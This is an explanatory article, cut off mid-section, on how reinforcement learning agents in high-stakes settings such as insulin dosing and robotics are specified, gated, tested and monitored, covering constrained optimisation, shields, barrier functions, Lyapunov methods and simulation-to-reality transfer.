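# The lifecycle of reinforcement learning agents in high-stakes environments

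## How a learning agent works and the stages it passes through

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In supervised learning, the more familiar branch, people supply the correct answer to every training example. A reinforcement learning agent receives only a score, which may arrive long after the action that earned it. The method suits problems in which one decision affects the next, such as playing Go, steering a robot or treating a patient over several days. An agent can lose a million games without harming anyone, but its mistakes in a hospital can injure people. The agent's lifecycle is the sequence in which the organisations that build and use it train it, test it, give it control and later update it, and they have to do all of this without letting it learn by harming patients.

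For example, Wang, Liu and colleagues built an agent in Shanghai that recommends insulin doses for hospital inpatients. Doctors would otherwise adjust these doses using guidelines and experience. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the agent.

### The agent and its environment

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Here the environment is the patient. The state consists of the age, diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and recent glucose readings in the hospital record. Wang and colleagues divided each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime. The action is a dose between 1 and 40 units. The reward is a score between −1 and 1 for each glucose reading. Readings below 70 mg/dL, which indicate hypoglycaemia, score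 −1, and the other scores are calculated with a standard formula for glucose risk.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, such as a hospital stay, usually with later rewards counting for less. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give the expected discounted return from a starting state s as

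$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^{2} R_3 + \cdots \mid S_1 = s\big]$$

where R_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. This is the value function of the policy. A companion function, Q, gives the expected return when the agent takes a particular action first and follows π afterwards. Training aims at a policy with the highest value.

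An invented example shows why the sum matters. Suppose a large dose brings rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and then −1, because the patient's glucose drops too far, while a smaller dose brings 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With γ at 0.9, the setting Wang and colleagues chose, the large dose returns 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.81 = 0.90 and the smaller one about 1.61. An agent that looked only at the next reading would pick the large dose, despite its lower return. The discount also limits how far ahead the agent plans. With seven steps a day, a reading one day ahead counts about 0.48 times as much as an immediate one, and a reading a week ahead less than 0.01 times as much, so harm that builds up over months has almost no effect on the sum.

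The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. It assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A hospital chart seldom meets that assumption, because it may not record a snack or a developing infection. When part of the state is hidden, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. As Gazi and colleagues note, treating the entire history as the state restores the assumption, though such a state may be too large to use. The insulin agent uses a neural network to compress the patient's record into a summary.

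An agent needs varied data to learn. Exploration means trying actions whose reward is uncertain, and exploitation means taking the action that looks best so far. An agent that learns online does both while it acts, whereas one that learns offline works from a fixed set of records. Wang and colleagues trained their agent offline, on records covering 12,981 patients and 119,941 days of treatment. They first fitted a model that predicts how a patient's glucose responds to a dose. They then trained the policy by trial and error on patients simulated with that model, penalizing it for straying from the doses that doctors had given.

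The doctors' prescribing is the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that produced the data. When it differs from the policy under study, the problem is called "off-policy". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that this label does not supply the assumptions needed to connect the two policies. Doctors treat the sickest patients differently, often for reasons that are not in the record.

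### What makes a setting high-stakes

Irreversible harm is the clearest sign of a high-stakes setting. A badly timed message from a fitness app is a nuisance, but an insulin overdose can kill. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require a higher standard of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software for gallbladder operations, similarly ties the strength of evidence required to how close the software's output comes to an irreversible cut.

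The worst failures also tend to be rare, which makes them hard to learn from and to rule out. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) observe in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that logs of a working system will probably contain very few safety violations, and that operators often take the safety limits for granted without writing them down. Small trials can miss rare failures too. Wang and colleagues gave their agent's doses to 16 patients and saw no severe hypoglycaemia. This is only partly reassuring, because if one patient in six were to suffer an episode, a group of 16 would still show none about one time in twenty.

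Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that exploratory actions on a real system also have consequences, so the agent has to perform reasonably well and act safely throughout its learning. They describe systems in which a single step lasts from an hour to several months. When outcomes come late, designers reward a substitute that arrives sooner. The insulin agent's designers, for example, base its reward on glucose readings rather than on the complications of diabetes. A substitute can mislead, as in Zhao's example of length of stay, which can reward a hospital for discharging patients too early.

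These features vary in degree, and their effects can accumulate. A policy for allocating outreach calls may do little harm with any one decision but still deprive a whole group of care by repeatedly passing over the same people.

### Scarce interaction and a changing environment

Gazi and colleagues trace much of the gap between research and use to two challenges. The agent cannot interact extensively with its target environment or a faithful simulator of it, and the environment changes so much between deployments that people have to revise the learning algorithm itself. They contrast this with an agent that beat champion players at Gran Turismo, a car-racing simulator. That agent could crash any number of times in training, and the game stayed essentially the same afterwards, so its developers could deploy it as a fixed policy.

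In a hospital, an agent has little data on each patient and may face conditions unlike those it was trained on. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) later tested the insulin agent in a randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. It made 760 recommendations for 75 patients over five days, or about ten per patient, which is very little data for learning how one person responds. The training records came from patients who ate standard hospital meals and were 92% Han Chinese. Wang and colleagues say that use outside the hospital would have to take diet and exercise into account.

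Gazi and colleagues propose a cycle with three parts. During a deployment, the agent learns online. Between deployments, analysts study the data offline to estimate which actions helped and which people they helped. They then redesign the system and deploy it again. HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, has gone through four deployments in this way. In the first, with healthy but sedentary adults, the app did not learn. It sent a suggestion with a probability of 60% at each decision point, only to gather data. The second deployment served people with mildly raised blood pressure, and its learning agent started from what analysts had found in the first.

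That second agent also kept the probability of every action away from 0 and 1. This restriction probably reduced the reward during the deployment, but analysts could use the resulting data to compare actions for the next one. Over the years the team has removed suggestions that did not work, added sensors and changed the reward. The cycle needs people because further training would not have made these changes.

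### The stages and their gates

A gate is a check with a stated pass condition that an agent must meet before it enters the next stage. The stages differ in what the agent may do and in who can stop it.

During specification there is no agent yet. Clinicians, managers and patients define the state, the actions and the reward, and any body that must approve the project can end it. The test at this gate is whether the task on paper is the task people care about. Zhao wants a record of who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken, and warns against expressing absolute prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can accept a violation in exchange for enough reward elsewhere. The insulin reward shows the difficulty. It gives readings of 68 and 30 the same score of −1, though the first calls for a glass of juice and the second may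 mean a coma. Protection against dangerous doses had to come from the penalty for straying from doctors' practice and from the doctors themselves.

In training, the agent acts on records or simulated patients, and its developers can stop it at any time. To leave this stage, it must reach a minimum level of performance within the safety rules. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that system owners usually set such a threshold before they grant access, so the agent's first policy, learned only from the old system's data, must already meet it.

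During offline evaluation, the agent still does not affect patient care. Evaluators test whether it at least matches the baseline policy, the existing way of making the decisions, on records it was not trained on, and they can stop the agent by withholding approval. They rely partly on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from data gathered under another. Records from other hospitals make the test harder. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents a second insulin agent, trained on data from 5,228 patients. Its estimated reward exceeded the clinicians' by 1.29 points in internal testing but by only 0.39 on outside data.

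In a silent trial, the agent receives live data and makes choices, but nobody carries them out, so the hospital can switch it off without affecting care. To pass this stage, the agent needs a working data feed and must still perform well on current patients. *The silent trial* describes a diagnostic model, which did not use reinforcement learning, for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its accuracy score fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than a coin toss, until its developers found and corrected the causes.

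Limited control is the first stage at which the agent can affect anyone. The agent may advise a person who decides, or act alone within a narrow range. In both insulin trials, a physician could reject any dose. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations in the 16-patient trial and 752 of 760 in the randomised one. Near-total acceptance may mean that the doses were good or that physicians approved them without real scrutiny, and the acceptance rate alone does not show which. Zhao therefore treats agent and clinician as one joint policy, and asks evaluators to record overrides and response times as well as outcomes.

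Ying and colleagues set the kind of pass condition a gate needs. Patients on the agent's doses could spend at most 6 percentage points less time in the target glucose range than patients of senior physicians, even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. That end was −2.7 points, so the agent passed. The test covered only supervised advice, since doctors confirmed the doses each morning. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes that a pilot should end in an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop, with the evidence needed for expansion fixed beforehand.

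The stages can overlap. Ying and colleagues began screening patients for the randomised trial in October 2021, before the 16-patient feasibility trial began in June 2022.

Under full control, the agent acts without case-by-case approval. Neither insulin trial went that far. Staff on duty and automatic protections are now responsible for stopping the agent. The protections are a safety filter, which replaces any action that would break a safety rule, and a fallback, a simpler procedure that takes over when the agent fails. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues allow for a fallback controller but do not want the agent to rely on it. The gate into this stage should therefore include tests of how the agent behaves unsupervised and whether the fallback works when someone stops the agent.

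Monitoring accompanies every stage in which the agent affects people. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a framework for upgrading software components in robots and similar systems, treats a newly activated version as provisional and allows four responses to what monitoring finds: continue, restrict, escalate to a person, or roll back to the previous version. Zhao proposes that hospitals monitor the mix of actions, outcomes by patient group, overrides and data quality. Monitoring in practice is less extensive than these proposals. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for empirical studies of clinical AI after development and included 18, only some of which followed systems in live use.

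An update produces a new agent, so it makes sense to send it back through the earlier gates. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, the new version first runs in shadow mode beside the old one while the system measures how much their outputs differ. There is disagreement over whether an agent should also keep learning by itself once people depend on it.

Withdrawal can be total or partial. The same framework distinguishes a hard rollback, which removes the new version at once, from a demotion to silent running or to lower-risk settings. The operator decides in advance which findings will trigger a withdrawal and who has the authority to act on them.

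### Which evidence serves which gate

Zhao arranges the evidence for healthcare agents in levels, where the higher levels depend on the lower ones but do not replace them. For example, a good randomised trial does not make up for a badly chosen reward. The table applies the same idea to the gates above.

| Gate | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| From specification to training | Review of states, actions, reward and safety rules by the people affected |
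| From training to offline evaluation | Simulation, and mathematical proof where a reliable model exists |
| From offline evaluation to silent trial | Estimates from past records, including records from other sites |
| From silent trial to limited control | Logs of the agent's choices on live data |
| From limited to full control | Randomised trials, field tests, trials of the fallback |
| Staying in use | Monitoring data and incident reports |
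| Return to use after an update | Old and new versions side by side, with earlier tests repeated |
| Withdrawal | Monitoring data that cross a limit set in advance |

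## Mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour

A mathematical guarantee is a theorem that an agent's behaviour will stay within a stated limit if certain assumptions hold. Such theorems are most useful early in the lifecycle, when the agent has no track record to examine. They differ in how strict the limit is and in how much engineers must know about the environment beforehand. Limits range from the weakest, which apply only to an average over many episodes, to the strictest, which apply to every step.

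### Limits on average cost

The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second score, the cost, to the ordinary model. For a mobile robot, the cost could be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The aim is the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_R^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^{\pi} \le d$$

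Cost has the same mathematical structure as reward, which helps to explain why this version is popular, according to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Both are sums over an episode, so an algorithm can merge them into one score. The standard method uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; \big[\,V_R^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_C^{\pi} - d)\,\big]$$

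The algorithm alternates between improving the policy on reward minus λ times cost and adjusting λ, which it raises if the measured cost exceeds d and lowers if the cost is below d. Designers can therefore choose the limit d and let the algorithm find the penalty λ, instead of guessing the size of a fixed penalty.

Suppose a short route gives a return of 10 with 0.3 collisions per episode, a long route gives 8 with none, and the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per episode. When the penalty per collision, λ, is about 6.7, the two routes score the same. The best permitted policy takes the short route one time in three, for an average return of 8.67. It collides as often as the limit allows, because nothing but the limit discourages collisions.

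An average limit of 0.1 collisions per episode permits one collision in every ten episodes, or ten collisions in one episode out of a hundred. The average also covers different starting states, so an agent's policy in a hospital could meet its limit while all the harm fell on one group of patients. If designers discount harm as they do reward, harm late in an episode hardly counts towards the limit.

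Most of these algorithms also guarantee nothing about the policies an agent tries before its final one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that limits cost throughout training. At each update, it makes the change closest to the one that would most improve the return, subject to a condition that keeps the expected cost near or below a set limit. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the later ones exceed the limit by at most a small margin. The margin depends on the bias in the algorithm's estimates and the number of trial episodes it runs.

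The theorem assumes that cost changes smoothly with the policy, that updates are small and that each update uses enough episodes. Meeting the last condition would take about 400 million episodes per update for a network with 100,000 parameters, using illustrative values for the other terms in the formula. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the conditions on episodes and step size. Their policies still worked on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, and in simulation they violated the safety limits far less often than policies from ordinary training. Because the theorem does not cover the policies they tested, these results are experimental evidence.

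The same experiments show why a hand-set safety penalty is hard to use. In a squatting task, ordinary training with such a penalty did about as well as the new algorithm when the penalty's weight was right. But the right weight varied from task to task, and the researchers knew of no way to choose it beforehand.

### Limits on probability and at every step

Designers can instead limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode, or require safety at every step with certainty. Suppose one robot has a single collision in every tenth episode, and another has ten collisions in every hundredth episode. Both average 0.1 collisions per episode. Requiring safety at every step rules out both robots, while a 5% limit on the probability of any collision during an episode rules out only the first, which has collisions in 10% of episodes compared with 1% for the second.

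The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. An algorithm can therefore enforce a limit on that probability by keeping the expected number below the limit. This approach is cautious because the expected number can be much higher than the probability. If a robot spends 50 steps too close to a person in one episode out of a hundred, the probability of an unsafe episode is only 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5. Mestres and colleagues still used this kind of substitute because learning tended to stall when they imposed the probability limit directly.

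A limit on the share of unsafe steps has to be very tight to keep whole episodes safe. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that meeting a safety limit on average over time is necessary but not sufficient for safety over a whole trajectory. A robot that is safe in 99% of its steps may still do something unsafe in every 100-step episode. To keep 99% of 500-step episodes free of violations, designers have to allow unsafe behaviour in no more than 0.002% of steps. If later steps are discounted, with a discount factor of 0.99, the formula of Mestres and colleagues guarantees safety in only about 70% of episodes unless designers tighten the limit further.

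An agent cannot learn to obey a safety limit that must hold at every step by trial and error alone, because it would have to break the limit to discover it. It needs information about the danger from another source.

### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance from a model of the dangers. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out at all times. After each switch, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn to save energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry. Building and using the shield takes four steps:

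1. The engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".
2. They write a coarse model of everything the environment might do. It includes the range of possible flows but not the relation between water level and energy use, which the agent has to learn.
3. A program combines the rules and the model into a game between the agent and its environment. It then finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The game for the tank has 602 states.
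4. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that keep it within those states. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve may admit 6 litres before it can close again, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. The shield has to intervene while the level still looks normal, because it may be too late to close the valve once the tank is almost full.

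In a driving simulation, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, whereas the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. A shield that replaces unsafe choices has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid them.

The guarantee assumes that the rules describe the real danger, that the shield receives correct readings and that the model includes everything the environment can do. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second and the agent opens it at 93 litres, the tank can overflow even though the shield works as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues also count any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the shield then stops restricting the agent's actions. Engineers who use this construction would need a separate alarm to detect the departure and start a fallback.

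### Shields built from limited data

Classic shields offer unconditional guarantees, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these as often too conservative. If every action carries some risk, a strict shield permits none. A probabilistic shield permits an action when the chance of a later violation is below a threshold, θ. Computing that chance requires the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which engineers rarely know. The paper's method estimates these probabilities while the agent acts, and updates the shield and the policy together.

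In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from past records alone. They put around each estimated probability an interval that narrows as the number of records grows. They permit only actions that remain below the threshold under the worst values within these intervals.

Suppose the threshold θ is 20%, and an action led straight to an unsafe state in 5% of recorded attempts and to the goal in the rest. With 100 attempts and a strict confidence level, the interval extends about 20 percentage points either way, so the worst case is about 25% and the shield blocks the action. With 10,000 attempts, the worst case is about 7% and the shield permits it.

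Galesloot and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times on each of four small simulated problems. With little data, the shielded agents generally did better than unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Unshielded agents with the same data did not reach the goal either, and their policies included unsafe moves. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded agents performed about equally well.

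The theorem guarantees, at a chosen confidence level (90% in the experiments), that the risk of every permitted action is below the threshold θ in the real environment. It doesn't limit the total risk over a series of actions, because the calculation starts afresh in each state and leaves out risks the agent has already taken. With θ at 20%, the shield could permit ten successive moves that each carry a 10% risk of disaster, for a combined risk of about 65%.

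The method also assumes that the engineers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. If they omit a possible transition, the model gives it a probability of zero, and more records of the other transitions will not correct the error. Finally, every state must have at least one action below the threshold. If a state has none, the software permits the actions closest to it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

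### Control barrier functions

Machines that move continuously need a different kind of filter. Engineers often use a control barrier function, h, which is positive where the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter permits an action only if h does not fall too quickly:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h$$

Consider an agent at distance x from a wall that has to stay at least 0.5 m away. Here h = x − 0.5. Moving towards the wall at speed u reduces h at the rate u, so the condition becomes

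$$u \le \alpha\,(x - 0.5)$$

With α at 1 per second, the agent may approach at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away, at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away, and not at all at 0.5 m. If it proposes 3 m/s at a distance of 2 m, the filter substitutes 1.5 m/s, the nearest permitted speed. The filter leaves a proposal of 1 m/s at that distance unchanged. Even an agent that always moves at the limit never crosses the boundary, because it slows as the gap shrinks. A larger α permits a faster approach and later braking.

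The formula describes continuous time, but computers act at intervals. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves that the guarantee carries over with an error that vanishes as the intervals shrink. The paper gives intervals of 0.01 seconds or less as typical for robot simulators. The guarantee also depends on the sensors, the machine and the choice of h, as the wall example shows.

| Assumption | What can happen when it fails |
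|---|---|
| The distance reading is correct | If the sensor reads 0.6 m too far, the agent can hit the wall at 0.1 m/s |
| The machine can slow down as fast as the limit requires | At 1.5 m/s, a vehicle that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop, so from 2 m away it hits the wall |
| The filter acts often enough | If the filter acts every two seconds, an agent moving at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m between checks |
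| h covers every danger | A filter for walls does not stop the agent from falling down a staircase |

Engineers can add a backup controller for some of these failures, but it needs its own tests on the real machine.

### Overcaution and training with the filter

Critics often object that filters make agents overcautious. Yang and colleagues note that a policy trained without knowledge of the filter can behave conservatively once the filter is added. They also warn that a filter that restricts exploration too much can prevent a humanoid robot from discovering efficient movements.

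Yang and colleagues' solution, CBF-RL, is to train the agent with the filter. The filter corrects unsafe actions, and the agent loses reward whenever it proposes one, so it learns to propose actions that need no correction. They compared versions of this training in a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often each agent reached its goal.

| Training | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
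|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

An agent trained with only the filter did worse when run without it than an agent trained with no protection, probably because it had come to depend on the filter's corrections. Most of the success without a filter came from the safety reward. Adding the filter to training prevented violations during training, but it raised the success rate without a filter by less than one percentage point, or by about four points when the researchers added random disturbances to the agent's movement.

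These figures support the claim that an agent can learn to respect a filter. They are weaker evidence about overcaution, because they measure how often the agent arrived, not how fast it moved or how much room it left. Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the filter, not to a policy that has learned from it.

Yang and colleagues then tested policies trained this way on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with the filter off. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have taken it into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, while a robot trained without the safety terms stumbled on them. These tests were demonstrations and did not yield a failure rate.

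*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with an ideal safety filter eventually performs as well as one optimised directly under the same strict safety limits. An ideal filter prevents every unsafe action and restricts the agent as little as possible. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety tasks, agents with a valid filter had no violations and matched or outperformed the baselines.

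The proof implies that overcaution comes from the model behind the filter. The shield for the water tank is the least restrictive one possible for its model, but the model allows for an inflow of 2 litres a second at any time. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.2 litres a second, the shield blocks many safe actions. Training cannot remove that restriction, but better data about the inflow could. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* recommends training the agent with the filter and then deploying both together, which seems the sounder choice wherever a failure could injure someone.

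### Safe exploration with Lyapunov functions

Barrier functions and shields start from a model that engineers already trust. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) shows how an agent can improve an imperfect model without leaving the region where it can recover. The paper defines safety as stability, which means that after any exploratory action, the system must be able to return to a chosen resting state, as a car returns to the middle of its lane.

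A Lyapunov function, v, measures how far the system is from recovery. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If every step under a policy lowers v, a system that starts inside the bowl stays there and eventually settles at the bottom. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which this happens.

To check for descent, the algorithm must predict the next state. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near past observations and large far from them. The algorithm treats an action as safe only if v decreases even under the pessimistic prediction. For example, if v is now 4 and the model predicts 3.5 for the next step, give or take 0.8, the pessimistic value is 4.3 and the check fails. After further measurements nearby, the margin might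 shrink to 0.3, which would lower the pessimistic value to 3.8, and the check would succeed.

Learning starts from a policy that is safe in a small region. The algorithm finds the largest region in which it can confirm descent. Among the actions there that cannot take the system outside the region, it picks the one whose result is most uncertain. It then adds the result to the model, improves the policy and repeats, and the region grows as uncertainty falls. If exploration reaches the edge of the region, the current policy takes over and brings the system back.

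Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of their method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor balances it. Their initial model had the wrong mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, they could show that a much larger region was safe, and the pendulum had never fallen. To speed up learning, they used narrower uncertainty margins than the full theorem requires, so the high-probability guarantee applied to each state separately and not to all states at once.

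The theorem has several assumptions, and they fail in different ways:

- **A safe starting policy.** Without one, the agent has no region in which to begin, and learning cannot start safely.
- **Accurate uncertainty.** If the model is too confident, the agent may take an action from which it cannot recover.
- **Smooth, predictable dynamics.** Measurements in one state say little about the next if the system changes abruptly, for example when a robot's foot hits the ground.
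- **A suitable Lyapunov function.** A poor choice can make the region so small that the agent learns little.

The method also scales badly, because the algorithm checks for descent on a grid of states. With 100 divisions per variable, a pendulum described by angle and speed needs 10,000 grid points, while a machine with 12 variables would need 10²⁴.

### Cautious tuning after offline learning

Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS) avoids this problem by adjusting only two numbers after training, the targets for total reward and total cost. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to keep an agent safe from learning through to operation. The agent first learns offline, so it cannot cause harm by exploring. Its policy takes the two targets as inputs, so the operator can change its behaviour by changing them.

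The policy does not reliably meet its targets. In some tasks, an agent whose cost target equalled the safety limit exceeded that limit, while in others it was needlessly cautious. PLS therefore starts with a pair of targets that the operators know to be safe and measures the results over several episodes. It fits one Gaussian process to the reward and another to the cost, then tries only pairs whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. At first it looks for more safe pairs, and later for the safe pair with the highest reward.

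Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six other methods on nine simulated robot tasks. Only PLS kept the average cost within the limit in every task. In a task where a four-legged robot ran in a circle, the same kind of policy incurred 2.23 times the permitted cost with fixed targets and 0.77 times with PLS. PLS also lowered the reward score from 0.47 to 0.41.

The theorem guarantees with high probability that every pair of targets PLS tries will meet the limit. However, the limit applies to expected cost, so, as in a constrained Markov decision process, an agent can satisfy the limit and still have some very harmful episodes. An operator who needs protection at every step would have to add a shield or another filter.

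PLS also needs a known safe pair of targets at the start, and the cost must change gradually as the targets change. If the first pair is unsafe, the agent causes excess harm from its first day in use. If the Gaussian process underestimates the cost, PLS may try unsafe targets, and Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur. The theorem also assumes that the relation between targets and cost is fixed. If the patients, roads or machines change, earlier measurements can make an unsafe pair look safe.

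## Training and testing in simulation

When an agent does not meet the assumptions of a safety theorem, developers have to run it to find out how it behaves. They usually begin in a simulator, a program that calculates how the environment would respond to each action. Most learning algorithms need millions of interactions before their policies are usable. On a real robot, that much practice takes time, wears out the hardware and can be unsafe, as Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe (2025) point out in *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*.

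A simulated robot can fall any number of times, and current simulators run thousands of copies of it at once. In some of the experiments below, each agent trained for 500 million steps. A real robot acting 20 times a second would need more than nine months of non-stop operation to take that many steps.

### How a simulator differs from the world

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that engineers often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference in a policy's expected return, J, between the two:

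$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\big|$$

No simulator removes the reality gap, but a policy that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality can still have a small performance gap. The table gives some of the causes of the reality gap that Aljalbout and colleagues list.

| Source of the gap | Usual simplification | Possible result in the real world |
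|---|---|---|
| Friction and contact | Rigid objects that touch at single points | A gripped object slips |
| Delay | Motors that respond at once | Movements become jerky or unstable at speed |
| Sensor noise | Random errors of a constant size | The policy fails when errors vary with light, heat or motion |
| Battery | Constant voltage | The motors deliver less force as the charge falls |
| Wear | A machine that never ages | Performance drifts over months of use |
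| Human behaviour | People who follow fixed patterns | The policy relies on reactions that real people do not have |

Small errors in a simulator can matter. If a robot moves at 1.5 m/s and its brakes respond 0.1 seconds later than in the simulator, it travels an extra 15 cm, enough to hit a person it would have missed in training. Learning can also magnify an error, because trial and error reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only in a faulty simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy that exploits simulator errors can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

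Safeguards can also widen the gap between simulation and reality. Laboratories often add virtual walls or an automatic slowdown to a real robot but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy first encounters them in the real world. This is another reason to train an agent together with its safety filter.

### Randomising the simulator or measuring the world

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator during training so that the policy learns to work in many versions of the world. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which changes lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which changes physical properties such as mass and friction. If the real world resembles some of the versions used in training, the policy has a good chance of working there.

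*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reviews the long record of randomisation in robotics. In 2017, researchers flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained on randomised computer-generated scenes. By 2019, OpenAI had trained a robotic hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube, using a version of the method that widens the ranges of randomised values as the policy improves. Randomisation alone was not enough for a four-legged robot in 2018, so engineers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

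In system identification, engineers run the real system, record how it responds and adjust the simulator's parameters until its predictions match. Each measurement takes time on the real system, so they have to decide how much to measure and how widely to randomise those parameters.

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) separately varied how much the simulator's parameters were measured and how much they were randomized. A few measured runs closed most of the gap between simulation and reality, and policies trained at the measured values did significantly better than policies trained on a range around them. The result applies where measurements can determine the parameters. It is less useful for wear or human behaviour, which change after the measurement.

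According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known theoretical bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation assume a finite set of actions, but most robot controllers choose from a continuous range. Engineers therefore have to measure on hardware how well a policy trained this way transfers.

In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation for a robot arm that pushes a box to within 3 cm of a target. They varied the box's mass (from 0.1 to 1 kg), friction and starting position, as well as the duration of each action and the error in the tracked position. They then tested the policies without further training on 12 combinations of real boxes and surfaces, with five attempts at each.

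Iannotta and colleagues also trained policies with an estimator, a small network that infers hidden properties of the box from its recent movements. Their best estimator learned by predicting the box's next position. The table compares the average return achieved with this estimator to that achieved with ordinary domain randomisation.

| Policy and task | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
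|---|---|---|
| Randomisation only, fixed centre of mass | 93% | 69% |
| Randomisation only, varying centre of mass | 68% | 32% |
| With estimator, fixed centre of mass | 99% | 78% |
| With estimator, varying centre of mass | 78% | 48% |

The real boxes weighed between 276 and 824 g, well within the range used in training, so unfamiliar weights do not explain the drop. The cause is probably something that the randomisation missed or modelled badly. Iannotta and colleagues found that the ranking of the policies in simulation broadly held on the real arm. For this task, simulation was therefore a better guide to which policy to choose than to how often it would succeed. A policy could pass a gate that requires a 90% success rate in simulation and still fail almost a third of the time in reality.

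### What benchmarks show about constrained training

Simulators also let researchers compare training algorithms on the same tasks. Safety studies usually compare constrained training methods, which limit an agent's expected cost. Most include Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty for cost during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO estimates how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, and picks the change with the highest estimated reward within the cost limit. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, CPO usually then checks the change and shrinks it if the estimates prove inaccurate.

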